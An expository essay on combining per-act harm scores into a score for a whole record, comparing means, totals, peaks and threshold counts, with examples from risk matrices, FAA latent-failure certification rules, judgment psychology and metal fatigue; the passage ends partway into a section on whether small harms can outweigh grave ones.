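# Scoring a sequence of actions for harm: averages, peaks and thresholds

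## What it means to score a sequence of actions for harm

A harm score for a sequence of actions is a single number or verdict for the harm in a whole run of behaviour, such as a lorry driver's shift, an aircraft's flight history, a clinic's prescriptions over a year, or one run of a computer program. Employers, insurers, courts and safety engineers need such scores to compare two records or to decide whether one is bad enough to act on. Once each action has been scored, someone still has to combine the scores, and reasonable ways of combining them can give different results. Two people can agree on the score of every action in two records and still disagree about which record is worse, because one averages the scores and the other takes the highest.

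The general problem is how to turn several numbers into one, and mathematicians call the functions that do this aggregation functions. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, surveys them and warns that none suits every problem, so anyone who uses one needs to justify the choice. He lists the properties a rule ought to have and then works out which rules have them.

### Four rules and three sequences

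Call the smallest step that receives its own score an *act*, and an ordered list of acts that someone judges together a *sequence*. A *severity score* is a number for the harm that one act does, from 0 for none to 100 for the gravest. A *scoring rule* is a function that takes the severity scores of a sequence, $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, and returns one number or verdict. Four simple rules do most of the work in practice:

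$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad \text{total} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad \text{peak} = \max_i x_i$$

$$\text{count above a limit } L = \text{the number of acts with } x_i \ge L$$

Three example sequences have 200 acts each. Sequence A has 199 acts at severity 1 and one at severity 90, like a driver's shift with 199 small discourtesies and one serious collision. Sequence B has all its acts at severity 2, like a shift with slightly worse discourtesies and no collision. Sequence C has 190 acts at severity 1 and ten at severity 60.

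| Sequence | Acts | Mean | Total | Peak | Acts at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 199 at 1, one at 90 | 1.445 | 289 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 200 at 2 | 2 | 400 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 190 at 1, ten at 60 | 3.95 | 790 | 60 | 10 |

B is worse than A by mean and total, but A is worse by peak and count. A is also worse than C by peak, while C is worse by the other three rules. The only comparison that holds under all four rules is that C is worse than B.

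The mean and the total had to agree here because the three sequences have the same length, and the mean is the total divided by that length. If the lengths were unequal, the two measures could rank the sequences differently. The count depends heavily on the limit. At a limit of 70, C has no acts to count and A becomes worse than C. At a limit of 2, B has 200 such acts and becomes the worst of the three.

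All four rules are what Marichal calls symmetric, meaning that the order of the acts does not affect the score. A collision at the start of a shift counts the same as one at the end. The mean and the peak are also "internal", because the result always lies between the smallest and largest input scores. The total is not internal, and B's total of 400 is so far above the 0 to 100 scale that it should not be read as a severity.

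### Acts that happened and sequences that might happen

The table scores finished records, and so it measures *realised harm*. Often the question is about *prospective risk*, the harm that a future sequence might do, and then there is a second round of combining. The statistician Rougier (2016), in *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, keeps the two rounds apart very cleanly. He fixes a hazard, a policy and a stretch of time. Some unknown number $N$ of harmful events will occur in that time, with losses $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_N$, and the total loss is

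$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

The inner layer combines the losses from the events in one possible future into a single loss, $T$, which is zero if nothing happens. $T$ is uncertain, so the outer layer deals with the range of values it might take. Rougier reserves "risk" for the whole curve that gives, for each amount $t$, the probability that $T$ exceeds $t$. If a single number is needed, he offers the expected value of $T$. In his example, there is a 0.3 chance of no event and a 0.7 chance of one event that costs £13 million, so the expected loss is £9.1 million.

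A sum inside and an average outside is only one possible pairing. Suppose a depot manager thinks that tomorrow's shift will look like B with probability 0.9 and like A with probability 0.1:

| Rule inside a shift | Average over possible shifts | Worst possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 388.9 | 400 (shift B) |
| Peak | 10.8 | 90 (shift A) |

"Worst case" can mean the worst act in a record (the inner layer) or the worst record that could turn up (the outer layer). For example, the worst possible shift by total contains no act above severity 2. Much confusion about harm scores comes from people using the phrase without saying which layer they mean. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, belongs to the outer layer.

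Rougier doubts that any single summary of the outer layer is enough. He claims that, for any summary a risk manager picks, he can construct two risk curves that agree on it even though a typical client would strongly prefer one of them. He states this confidently without proving it, but his examples are convincing. Two curves can have the same expected loss while one has a far longer tail of very large losses, and two others can have the same 95th percentile while one has a much larger expected loss.

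### What the severity numbers have to mean

Before anyone applies a rule, somebody has decided what the severity numbers mean. ASeverity of 60 could mean that an act is thirty times as bad as an act at 2, or only that it is worse.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, fixes only the order, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. An interval scale also fixes the differences, but its zero is a convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero. Medians and percentiles need only an order, while means also need equal intervals.

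Suppose the severities in the running example are only ordinal. An assessor may then rewrite every 2 as 1.2 without changing the 1s, the 60s or the 90, because this preserves the order. B's total drops from 400 to 240 and its mean from 2 to 1.2. A, still at 289 and 1.445, now ranks as more harmful than B on both measures, even though the acts are the same. The peaks are now 90, 1.2 and 60, so their order stays the same.

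Marichal shows in general what a rule must do if it ignores the order of the acts, never falls when a severity rises, and ranks sequences the same way under every such relabelling. Unless it returns the same number for everything, the rule must pick one position in the sorted list of severities (such as the largest, the median or the fifth largest) and report that score, possibly on a new scale. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) reach a similar conclusion in a wider survey, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, where the most prominent rules use only minimum and maximum operations and the selection of particular inputs.

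Comparing sequences of different lengths by their total harm makes sense only if a score of zero represents no harm, whereas comparing them by their mean harm doesn't require this. Suppose one sequence has three acts of severity 5 and another has a single act of severity 20. Their totals are 15 and 20, and their means are 5 and 20. An interval scale permits adding 10 to every score, which changes the totals to 45 and 30 and reverses the ranking. The means become 15 and 30, so their order stays the same.

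Some quantities have a true zero but still can't be usefully added. Rougier recommends losses that are "extensive", which means they accumulate by addition, as money does. Adding up the concentration of soot in ground-level air over places or hours gives nothing useful, so he suggests first converting it into lost years of healthy life. He also warns that a measurable loss is only a stand-in for harm, and that very large losses may do disproportionately large harm.

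Not everyone accepts Stevens's restrictions. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal scores often gives fruitful results, and thought that banning the practice would serve no good purpose. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, recounts the long dispute that followed, in which critics replied that statistical procedures require assumptions about how numbers are distributed but not about where they came from. Hand traces much of the dispute to a difference in aims, since some people want numbers that represent real relations between things and others want numbers that predict well. That seems the right way to divide the cases here. An insurer whose average of rough severity ranks predicts next year's claims has a useful predictor. But if the insurer uses the same average to say that driver B did more harm than driver A, the claim is about the harm itself, and the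 relabelling problem applies in full.

Careless scales have done their most visible damage in risk matrices, which are tables with categories of frequency along one side, categories of severity along the other, and a priority such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It also showed that they can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and that when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

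His argument for that last claim can be checked by hand. Let frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and let frequency equal 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, so it ranks above the first hazard even though its risk is only 0.035.

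Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on twelve real infections that Canadian patients could catch from transfused blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox worried about. The low category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but the matrix did not rate any infection above a riskier one. That reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards derived from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Grouping very different risks in one category is clearly a practical problem, but there is less evidence that reversals happen in practice.

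Engineers also do arithmetic on other ordinal scales. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method for finding weak points in a design, they rank severity from 1 to 10 and multiply that rank by others to get a "risk priority number". Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplying seems reasonable once digits replace the words.

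### Per act, per hour or per year

Before applying any rule, the scorer must also choose the unit to score, such as a single event or a week. Krisper retells an example of Cox's in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Each leak from the second machine is 160 times larger, but the first machine loses more than five times as much fuel in a week (52.5 pounds against 10). On an American military risk matrix, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency rating, so their priority would depend on the severity of a single leak, and the second machine would rank higher even though it spills less fuel overall.

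Measuring harm per hour can also reverse the ranking in the running example. If A's acts took ten hours and B's took twenty, A did 28.9 points of harm per hour and B did 20, although B has the higher mean per act. The hourly figure is the better guide for choosing between two drivers for a fixed number of hours, while the figure per act is better if the job is a fixed number of deliveries and each delivery is an act.

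The definition of an act matters just as much and is easier to manipulate. Suppose a clerk logs the grave act in A as three steps of severity 30 each. The total stays at 289, the mean barely changes, the peak falls from 90 to 30, and the count of acts at 50 or above falls from one to none. Any rule that depends on the severity of single acts needs a firm convention for where one act ends and the next begins.

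Official standards do not always specify a single unit of measurement. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate how exposed drivers are to a dangerous situation. According to Krisper, they may measure this by how often the situation occurs or by the share of operating time spent in it. The choice can change the rating entirely. In a borderline case, a lower exposure rating can move a product from the strictest safety level to the next one down, which Krisper says halves the development effort. Manufacturers therefore have a motive to prefer whichever measure gives the lower rating.

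Prospective risk is defined over a period of time. Rougier shows that the familiar formula "probability times impact" approximates expected loss well only when more than one event in the period is very unlikely, which he takes to mean a probability below one in twenty. A hazard that strikes on average once in five years meets that condition over one year but not over two.

### Four tests for a scoring rule

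Four questions bring out most of what separates the rules.

1. Does a worse act raise the score? Replace one act with a more severe one and see whether the score goes up.
2. Does padding leave the score unchanged? *Padding* means adding harmless acts, at severity 0, to a sequence.
3. Does repetition raise the score? Carry out the whole sequence twice and score the result as one sequence.
4. Can trivial acts outweigh a grave one, if there are enough of them?

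| Test | Mean | Total | Peak | Count at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse act raises the score | Yes | Yes | Only if it becomes the worst | Only if it crosses the limit |
| Padding leaves it unchanged | No, it falls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition raises it | No | Yes | No | Yes, if any act reaches the limit |
| Trivial acts can outweigh a grave one | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four rules meet a weaker version of the first test, which requires only that making an act worse never lowers the score. A rule that fails this version is hard to defend for any purpose. The stronger version, which requires the score to rise, is more debatable. If one of A's trivial acts rises from 1 to 40, for example, the peak is still 90, which may or may not bother the person using it.

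The padding test checks whether 0 is a neutral element, a value that can be included with the others without changing the result. This is one of the properties listed in *Bounded Generalized Mixture Functions* (2018). Economists who measure poverty have met the same problem. In *An Aspect of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons*, Hassoun (2014) argues that poverty should not decline merely because a rich person joins the population, and shows that the standard indexes violate this. The harmless acts around a harmful one do not make its victims better off, just as the rich person's arrival does not make the poor better off.

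Poverty research also has a counterpart to repetition. Many poverty indexes satisfy "replication invariance", which means that copying the whole population leaves measured poverty unchanged. Hassoun and Subramanian prove in *Variable Population Poverty Comparisons* that this property conflicts with other plausible requirements, and they take this to raise the question of whether the proportion of poor people matters or their absolute number. For harm, the answer depends on what the score is for. A score for how careful a driver is should stay the same after a second identical shift, which is no evidence of less care, but a score for the damage done should rise because two collisions are worse than one.

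The right answer to the fourth test depends on the kind of harm. The leaking machines' small spills outweigh the big one because together they release more fuel. But many people would deny that any number of bruises equals a death. The international standard on risk assessment that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists as a limitation of risk matrices that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. This is a defect when the harms are fuel leaks, though some people would call it correct for injuries.

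None of the four rules does all of the following: count a sequence as more harmful whenever an act in it gets worse, ignore harmless padding, respond to repetition, and keep trivial acts from outweighing a grave one. A procedure called leximin does. It compares the worst acts of two sequences, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on, treating a missing act as harmless. The drawback is that a single act at 61 counts as worse than any number of acts at 60. Marichal notes that leximin is a way of ranking, not an aggregation function. It orders sequences without giving them numbers, so the depot manager has no scores to average over tomorrow's possible shifts.

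## Averages and how they hide a grave act

The mean is the most familiar of the four rules, and it is the only one that padding can lower. Suppose a sequence has $n$ acts, one of severity $S$ and the rest harmless. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{S + 0 + \dots + 0}{n} = \frac{S}{n}$$

If one act in a sequence of $n$ acts has severity $S$ and the others have severity zero, the mean is $S/n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows, however large $S$ is. An act of severity 90 gives a mean of 9 in a sequence of ten acts and 0.09 in a sequence of a thousand, although the victim's injuries are the same in both. We call this effect *dilution*.

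Adding $k$ harmless acts to any sequence of $n$ acts multiplies its mean by $n/(n+k)$. Adding 800 harmless acts to sequence A, the shift with the collision, lowers its mean from 1.445 to 289/1,000, or 0.289. If a depot investigates every shift with a mean above 1, the driver in A can avoid investigation by adding only 89 harmless acts.

The extra acts don't even have to be harmless. If the total so far is $T$, a new act of severity $x$ lowers the mean whenever $x$ is below the current mean:

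$$\frac{T + x}{n + 1} < \frac{T}{n} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x < \frac{T}{n}$$

If the driver in A commits 800 more small discourtesies, each at severity 1, the total rises from 289 to 1,089, but the mean falls from 1.445 to 1.089. The driver gets a better score after doing more harm. Long records made up mostly of routine entries, such as the logs of AI agents, are especially prone to this distortion.

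### Why weighting does not help

An obvious repair is to give some acts more weight than others, for instance the recent ones. A weighted average has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

No severity $x_i$ is larger than the peak, so the weighted sum can't be larger than the peak either. It equals the peak only if all the weight falls on acts that share the highest severity, because any weight on a milder act pulls the score down. A scorer who fixes the weights by position, before seeing the record, doesn't know where the grave act will be and so can't be sure of putting all the weight on it.

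Recency weighting makes a grave act prominent for a short while, then hides it faster than the plain mean does. A common rule gives the newest act a tenth of the weight and the old score the other nine tenths. Suppose the collision in A comes last and the score just before it is 1. The collision lifts the score to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.9. Each harmless act after that multiplies the score by 0.9, which leaves it at 1.2 after 20 of them and 0.05 after 50. The plain mean after the same 50 harmless acts would still be 1.156.

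Weights can also depend on severity. If each act's weight is proportional to its severity, the score is the sum of the squared severities divided by the sum of the severities. For A that is 8,299/289, or about 28.7. Padding with harmless acts has no effect because they get no weight, but adding 800 small discourtesies lowers the score to 8.4. More strangely, making an act worse can lower the score, which never happens with any of the four simple rules. If one of A's trivial acts rises from 1 to 2, the score drops from 28.72 to 28.63.

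### When an average is the right measure

The mean is still useful for some comparisons. Suppose one driver makes 1,000 deliveries in a year and has ten scrapes of severity 20, while another makes 100 deliveries and has five scrapes of the same severity. The first driver has the higher total severity, 200 compared with 100, but the lower average per delivery, 0.2 compared with 1. The first driver is therefore the better choice for next year's deliveries. The harmless deliveries count in that driver's favour because any of them could have led to a scrape.

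This suggests that the denominator should include an act only if the harm in question could have happened during it. For example, it would include a delivery but not an hour parked in the depot with the engine off.

An average is also right for pricing or limiting exposure. An insurer that charges by the mile needs the average loss per mile. Multiplying that average by the miles driven gives the total loss, so long stretches of safe driving don't hide any losses. Limits on workplace noise also use a daily average, because hearing damage builds up with exposure.

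Flying seems to be a similar case, because airliners fly for different lengths of time and a rate per hour makes them comparable. Aviation regulators have used such a rate for decades, but they have also argued for about thirty years about what it leaves out.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of aircraft systems by how bad their effects would be. A "catastrophic failure condition" would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Section 25.1309, the general safety rule for systems on large airliners, requires every such condition to be "extremely improbable". Under the current definitions, from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), this means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of that type.

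Engineers interpret the phrase as a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years logs 90 million hours. At the target rate, the expected number of occurrences of one particular catastrophic condition is 0.09.

The figure is an average over the fleet. The FAA's draft circular *System Design and Analysis* defines it as the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability of the condition on a typical flight of average length, then divide it by that length.

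That division can make the same risk look smaller on a longer flight. Suppose a fault matters only at touchdown and has a probability of $10^{-8}$ per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is $10^{-9}$ per hour, which meets the target. Over a one-hour flight, it is $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the target, though the landing is equally dangerous. Under the FAA circular, engineers therefore evaluate the probability per flight, rather than per hour, for failures that matter only in one phase of flight.

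Latent failures are the harder problem, since nobody detects them when they occur. A backup valve may stick while the main valve is working normally, so the crew will have no reason to notice. The fault stays hidden until a mechanic finds it or someone needs the valve.

Suppose the backup sticks at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. Right after an inspection, the chance that it is stuck is zero. After $t$ hours it is about $10^{-6} \times t$, so it reaches one in a thousand just before the next inspection and averages half of that, one in 2,000. Suppose also that the main valve fails at $10^{-6}$ per hour, and that losing both valves destroys the airplane. The average rate of catastrophe is

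$$\underbrace{10^{-6} \times \frac{1{,}000}{2}}_{\text{chance the backup is stuck}} \times \underbrace{10^{-6}}_{\text{main valve fails}} = 5 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

The fleet's average risk is $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, half the target, but no flight has that risk. Most flights leave with a working backup and have almost no risk from this pair of failures. The rest leave with a stuck backup and have a risk of $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is 2,000 times the average and 1,000 times the target. The average is again $S/n$, with $S = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 2{,}000$.

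Some engineers make the calculation more cautious by using the full inspection interval instead of half. That doubles the result to $10^{-9}$, about the risk just before an inspection when the backup's state is unknown. This is still a thousand times lower than the risk on a flight with a stuck backup.

The average also fails to distinguish between quite different designs. All three below have an inspection every 1,000 hours and the same average.

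| Design | Latent failure, per hour | Active failure, per hour | Average catastrophe rate, per hour | Share of flying time with the latent failure | Catastrophe rate during that time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 2,000 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Rare latent, frequent active | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 200,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
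| Frequent latent, rare active | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 1 in 20 | $10^{-8}$ |

In one sense the three designs are equally safe. No passenger knows which airplanes carry the latent failure, so a passenger's chance of dying is the same with each design, as is the expected number of crashes across the fleet. If the failure rates are right and the mechanics do every inspection, it's hard to see what a passenger gains from a further limit.

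Both assumptions can fail. If mechanics stop inspecting the backup, more and more airplanes will fly with a stuck backup, and the average will climb towards the figure in the last column. The risk can't exceed that figure, however badly the engineers have misjudged the latent failure. The figure is ten thousand times higher for the second design than for the third.

### How regulators separated specific risk from average risk

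In 2006 the FAA asked an advisory committee to bring together the different approaches to "specific risk". The notice assigning the task (FAA, 2006) defined this as the risk to an airplane under certain conditions, for example after a latent failure, and distinguished it from average risk. Earlier committees on flight controls, engines and general systems had all considered the subject, but their recommendations were inconsistent.

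The new working group, with members from manufacturers and regulators, reported to the FAA in 2010. It defined specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". A specific risk may be above, below or equal to the average, so the group singled out those "of concern", which arise when the airplane is one failure away from a catastrophe or when the risk on the flight exceeds the average targets. Those targets are $10^{-9}$ per hour for catastrophic conditions and $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" ones, the next category down. The stuck backup meets both criteria.

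The group surveyed existing practice and found that the rules on latent failures varied. FAA guidance on thrust reversers, which can bring down an airplane if they deploy in flight, covered any latent failure expected to occur during the life of the fleet. With that failure present, no single further failure could deploy a reverser, and the remaining risk had to be below $10^{-6}$ per hour. The guidance set these limits because variability and uncertainty could make an average risk analysis invalid. The rule on fuel tanks likewise allowed no single further failure to create an ignition source, unless the latent failure was extremely remote. Regulators wrote it to prevent another explosion like the one that destroyed TWA flight 800 in 1996, for which several of the candidate causes involved a latent failure plus one more. The general rule for aircraft systems, however, let an airplane fly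 one failure away from a catastrophe as long as the average risk met the target. Across systems, the limits on remaining risk ranged from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, and manufacturers and regulators spent a lot of time renegotiating them for each new airplane.

The working group agreed on most subjects, but its recommendations on latent failures drew seven dissenting opinions. Industry members considered consistency the main benefit, and the group did not identify a measurable gain in safety.

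The FAA adopted its version in August 2024. It stated that the existing regulations did not stop it from certifying an airplane on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. It also stated that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some past accidents and incidents. Two new paragraphs of § 25.1309 deal with the problem.

Paragraph (b)(4) covers every "significant" latent failure, meaning one that could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer has to eliminate it as far as practical, or else minimise the time it can go unnoticed. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet the usual probability targets even with the latent failure already present.

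Paragraph (b)(5) covers the most exposed case, a catastrophe that takes only two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show three things:

1. It is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a second backup.
2. Given any single latent failure, the "residual average probability" of the catastrophe from all later active failures is "remote".
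3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The residual average probability is the probability that remains once the latent failure is present. It is averaged only over flights that carry the latent failure, so healthy flights can't dilute it. Engineers have traditionally called a failure "probable" if its probability is above $10^{-5}$ per hour, and "remote" is the next category down.

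With that figure, only one of the three designs in the table, the one with equal rates, meets both the second and third conditions. The design with the frequent active failure breaks the second, because its residual rate is $10^{-4}$. The design with the frequent latent failure breaks the third, because the backup is stuck for about one hour in twenty. If the manufacturer of the equal-rate design can also show that another backup is impractical, the airplane may legally fly with a risk that is sometimes 2,000 times its average.

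The rule still needs the old average to control the number of crashes, while the new conditional limits control how dangerous any one flight can be. Without the average, a design that only just met the second and third conditions could have a catastrophe rate of $10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the target for the fleet.

Elsewhere the FAA assumes a failure will happen instead of relying on its probability. A single failure must not cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. For jammed flight controls, the agency considers numerical probabilities impractical, so engineers must assume a jam and show that the airplane can still land. Any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1/1000 or less.

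### What the industry objected to

The first draft of paragraph (b)(4) was stricter. If a manufacturer could not practically eliminate a significant latent failure, the draft would have limited the failure's probability to 1/1000 between inspections, unless the manufacturer proved that this was also impractical. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit would apply even where a catastrophe required four or five failures at once. The FAA agreed and moved the number into its guidance as one possible way to comply. It noted that the working group had recommended 1/1000 only for catastrophes that take two failures.

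Garmin also proposed the exemption for systems that meet their targets with the latent failure already present. The FAA accepted this too, although the European rule has no such exemption. The change looks sound because, if the worst flight already meets the target, a low fleet average can't conceal a flight that misses it.

Boeing, Gulfstream and two trade associations wanted (b)(4) to set out which latent failures are acceptable, depending on the probability and severity of the outcome. The FAA kept this out of the rule but put the approach for catastrophic conditions into its guidance. Boeing also wanted the 1/1000 limit in (b)(5) to apply to each latent failure over its longest possible exposure. The FAA instead followed the European wording, which applies the limit to the summed probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with an active one. If ten latent failures each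 have a probability of 1/2000, and any of them would turn the same active failure into a catastrophe, each is within the limit by itself, but together they come to 1/200, which exceeds it.

In its broadest objection, Garmin questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying specific-risk limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that the proper baseline was the European rule, in force since 2020, which manufacturers already had to meet, so the extra cost would be minimal at most. That reply is fair on cost, but it does not show that the limits prevent accidents. The better argument for them is still that an average depends on failure rates and inspections that may turn out worse than planned.

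### People average too

A human reviewer may also give the collision in A's record too little weight, as the formula does. When people form an overall impression of several things, their judgments often behave like an average.

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, tested this in seven studies, one of them about penalties. The researchers had noticed road signs in Michigan that threatened drivers who hit a construction worker with 15 years in jail plus a $7,500 fine, and suspected that the fine made the whole penalty sound milder. They asked 112 students to imagine a road sign stating the penalty for littering and rate the penalty's severity from 1 to 7. One group gave a $750 fine an average rating of 5.83, and another gave the same fine plus two hours of community service 5.22. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and a little over 0.4 standard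 deviations.

People who design penalties seem to expect the opposite. When Weaver and colleagues asked 29 government employees which of the two penalties they would recommend to discourage littering, 25 chose the one with community service.

The extra penalty would have raised the rating if the students had judged by the total, and made no difference if they had judged by the worst part. A mean fits the direction of the result, though the study can't show that the students were computing one. A plain mean of the two parts would require a rating of about 4.6 for community service alone, but no group rated it alone.

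The students may just have found it difficult to combine dollars with hours, so Weaver and colleagues also tested scholarships in which both parts were sums of money. Students rated a tuition credit of $1,750 at 4.29 out of 7 for generosity, but rated the same credit plus $15 for textbooks at only 3.34. Longer descriptions might also simply make a weaker impression. In a study of hotel advertisements, adding a three-star restaurant to a five-star pool lowered what people would pay for a room from about $109 to $92. In a follow-up, adding a five-star restaurant did not lower it, which suggests that length alone was not the cause, but this is weak evidence because the follow-up had only about twenty participants.

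The employees saw both penalties side by side, while each student saw only one. Someone who sees both will easily notice that one includes everything in the other and more, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the chance to compare. This doesn't weaken the finding about the students, and it may make it more relevant to harm scores, because reviewers often judge one record at a time.

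Nobody in these studies judged a record of harmful acts, so applying the findings to such records is an extrapolation. If the pattern carries over, a reviewer who reads about a collision and several small discourtesies could judge the record less harshly than one who reads about the collision alone. When Weaver and colleagues told participants to memorise each component of a scholarship instead of forming a general impression of it, the participants' judgments moved closer to adding the components' values than averaging them. For the same reason, a reviewer who has to score every act before judging the whole record may be less prone to averaging.

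## Totals and the chance of at least one grave event

Adding the severities instead of averaging them removes the dilution. Padding the sequence with harmless actions leaves the total unchanged, and extra discourtesies raise it, so a driver can't lower the total by doing more.

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If only harm is at stake and harms add up, this amounts to choosing the sequence with the lowest expected total harm. Writing $X_i$ for the uncertain harm of act $i$,

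$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} E[X_i]$$

Suppose a driver makes 200 deliveries, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision of severity 90. The expected total is 200 × 0.001 × 90 = 18. It stays at 18 even if all the deliveries use the same road and become more dangerous together when it is icy, because the equation holds whether or not the outcomes are independent.

Adding severities assumes that the harm of each act doesn't depend on the other acts. Suppose a hospital has two ambulance exits and a contractor's van blocks one of them. That might deserve a severity of 5, since ambulances can use the other exit. If a second van blocks the other exit and also scores 5, the total of 10 is too low, because no ambulance can now leave. The total can also be too high, because a second scrape on a door that already needs replacing does almost no further harm. A scorer can take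 earlier acts into account, but then the same act gets different severities at different points in the sequence, and the order of the acts matters.

### Adding up damage in metal

Engineers use a total of this kind to predict when metal will fail from fatigue, the gradual damage from loads that the part could easily bear once. They load specimens repeatedly at one level of stress and count the cycles until failure, $N$. Under the Palmgren–Miner rule, each cycle at that level uses up $1/N$ of the part's life. If a part goes through $n_j$ cycles at each level $j$, its damage is

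$$D = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N_j}$$

and the rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1. The raw stresses never enter the sum. Engineers first convert them into shares of a life, which can sensibly be added.

The rule treats the damage from each cycle as independent of the rest. This simplifies how loads interact, but the rule is still widely used in aerospace, according to Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*. For an aircraft wing, the sum combines one large cycle per flight, as the airplane leaves the ground and returns, with many smaller ones from gusts and manoeuvres. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) reports that the rule is also the most common choice for bridges because it is simple and agrees well with past fatigue data.

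Miner's rule has a known weakness in that it ignores the order of the loads. Manson and Halford (1980) report in *Practical Implementation of the Double Linear Damage Rule and Damage Curve Approach* that metal stressed heavily first and lightly afterwards usually fails before the damage sum reaches 1. In the opposite order, the sum can go above 1 before the metal fails.

Kalluri and Bonacuse (2000) tested this on a high-temperature cobalt-based alloy, always applying the heavy load first. Under repeated stretching and compression, specimens lasted an average of 825 cycles at the heavy load and 39,255 at the light one. Suppose a specimen has used 40% of its life at the heavy load, or 330 cycles. The rule predicts that 60% of its life remains, or about 23,550 light cycles. In most of the tests, which also included twisting, Kalluri and Bonacuse found that the rule overestimated the remaining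 life by more than a factor of two.

Manson and Halford's explanation is that damage builds up along a different curve at each load. Under a light load, it grows slowly for most of the part's life and then rapidly near the end. Under a heavy load, more of it comes early. Once heavy cycles have done that early damage, the part is already far along the curve for the light load. For $n_1$ cycles at one load followed by a second load until failure, their formula gives the share of life left at the second load as

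$$\frac{n_2}{N_2} = 1 - \left(\frac{n_1}{N_1}\right)^{(N_1/N_2)^{0.4}}$$

For the alloy, that leaves about 18% of the light-load life after the 330 heavy cycles, or roughly 7,000 cycles instead of 23,550. If the specimen instead uses up 40% of its light-load life first, the formula leaves it 99% of its heavy-load life, while the Palmgren–Miner rule leaves 60%. Kalluri and Bonacuse found that the formula's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured lives in most of their tests.

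The direction of the effect depends on the material. In woven composite laminates with impact damage, *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) found the opposite, with early failure when the light load came first. *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) cites earlier research in which sums at failure ranged from 0.001 to 10. Fixed severities can't correct for the effect of order, because the total is the same whatever the order.

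Engineers also have to decide whether very small loads count. Bridge designers assume that a steel detail will last forever if every cycle stays below a certain stress, so $1/N$ is zero and no number of such cycles does any damage. Other methods give small cycles a little weight, so enough of them can break the part. Tests can help settle how to treat small loads on metal, but whether enough small harms to people can outweigh a grave one is a moral question.

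### Headaches and lives

If severities are added up, enough small harms will always outweigh a grave one. It takes more than $S/x$ acts of severity $x$ to outweigh a single act of severity $S$, so 91 discourtesies of severity 1 outweigh the collision in sequence A.

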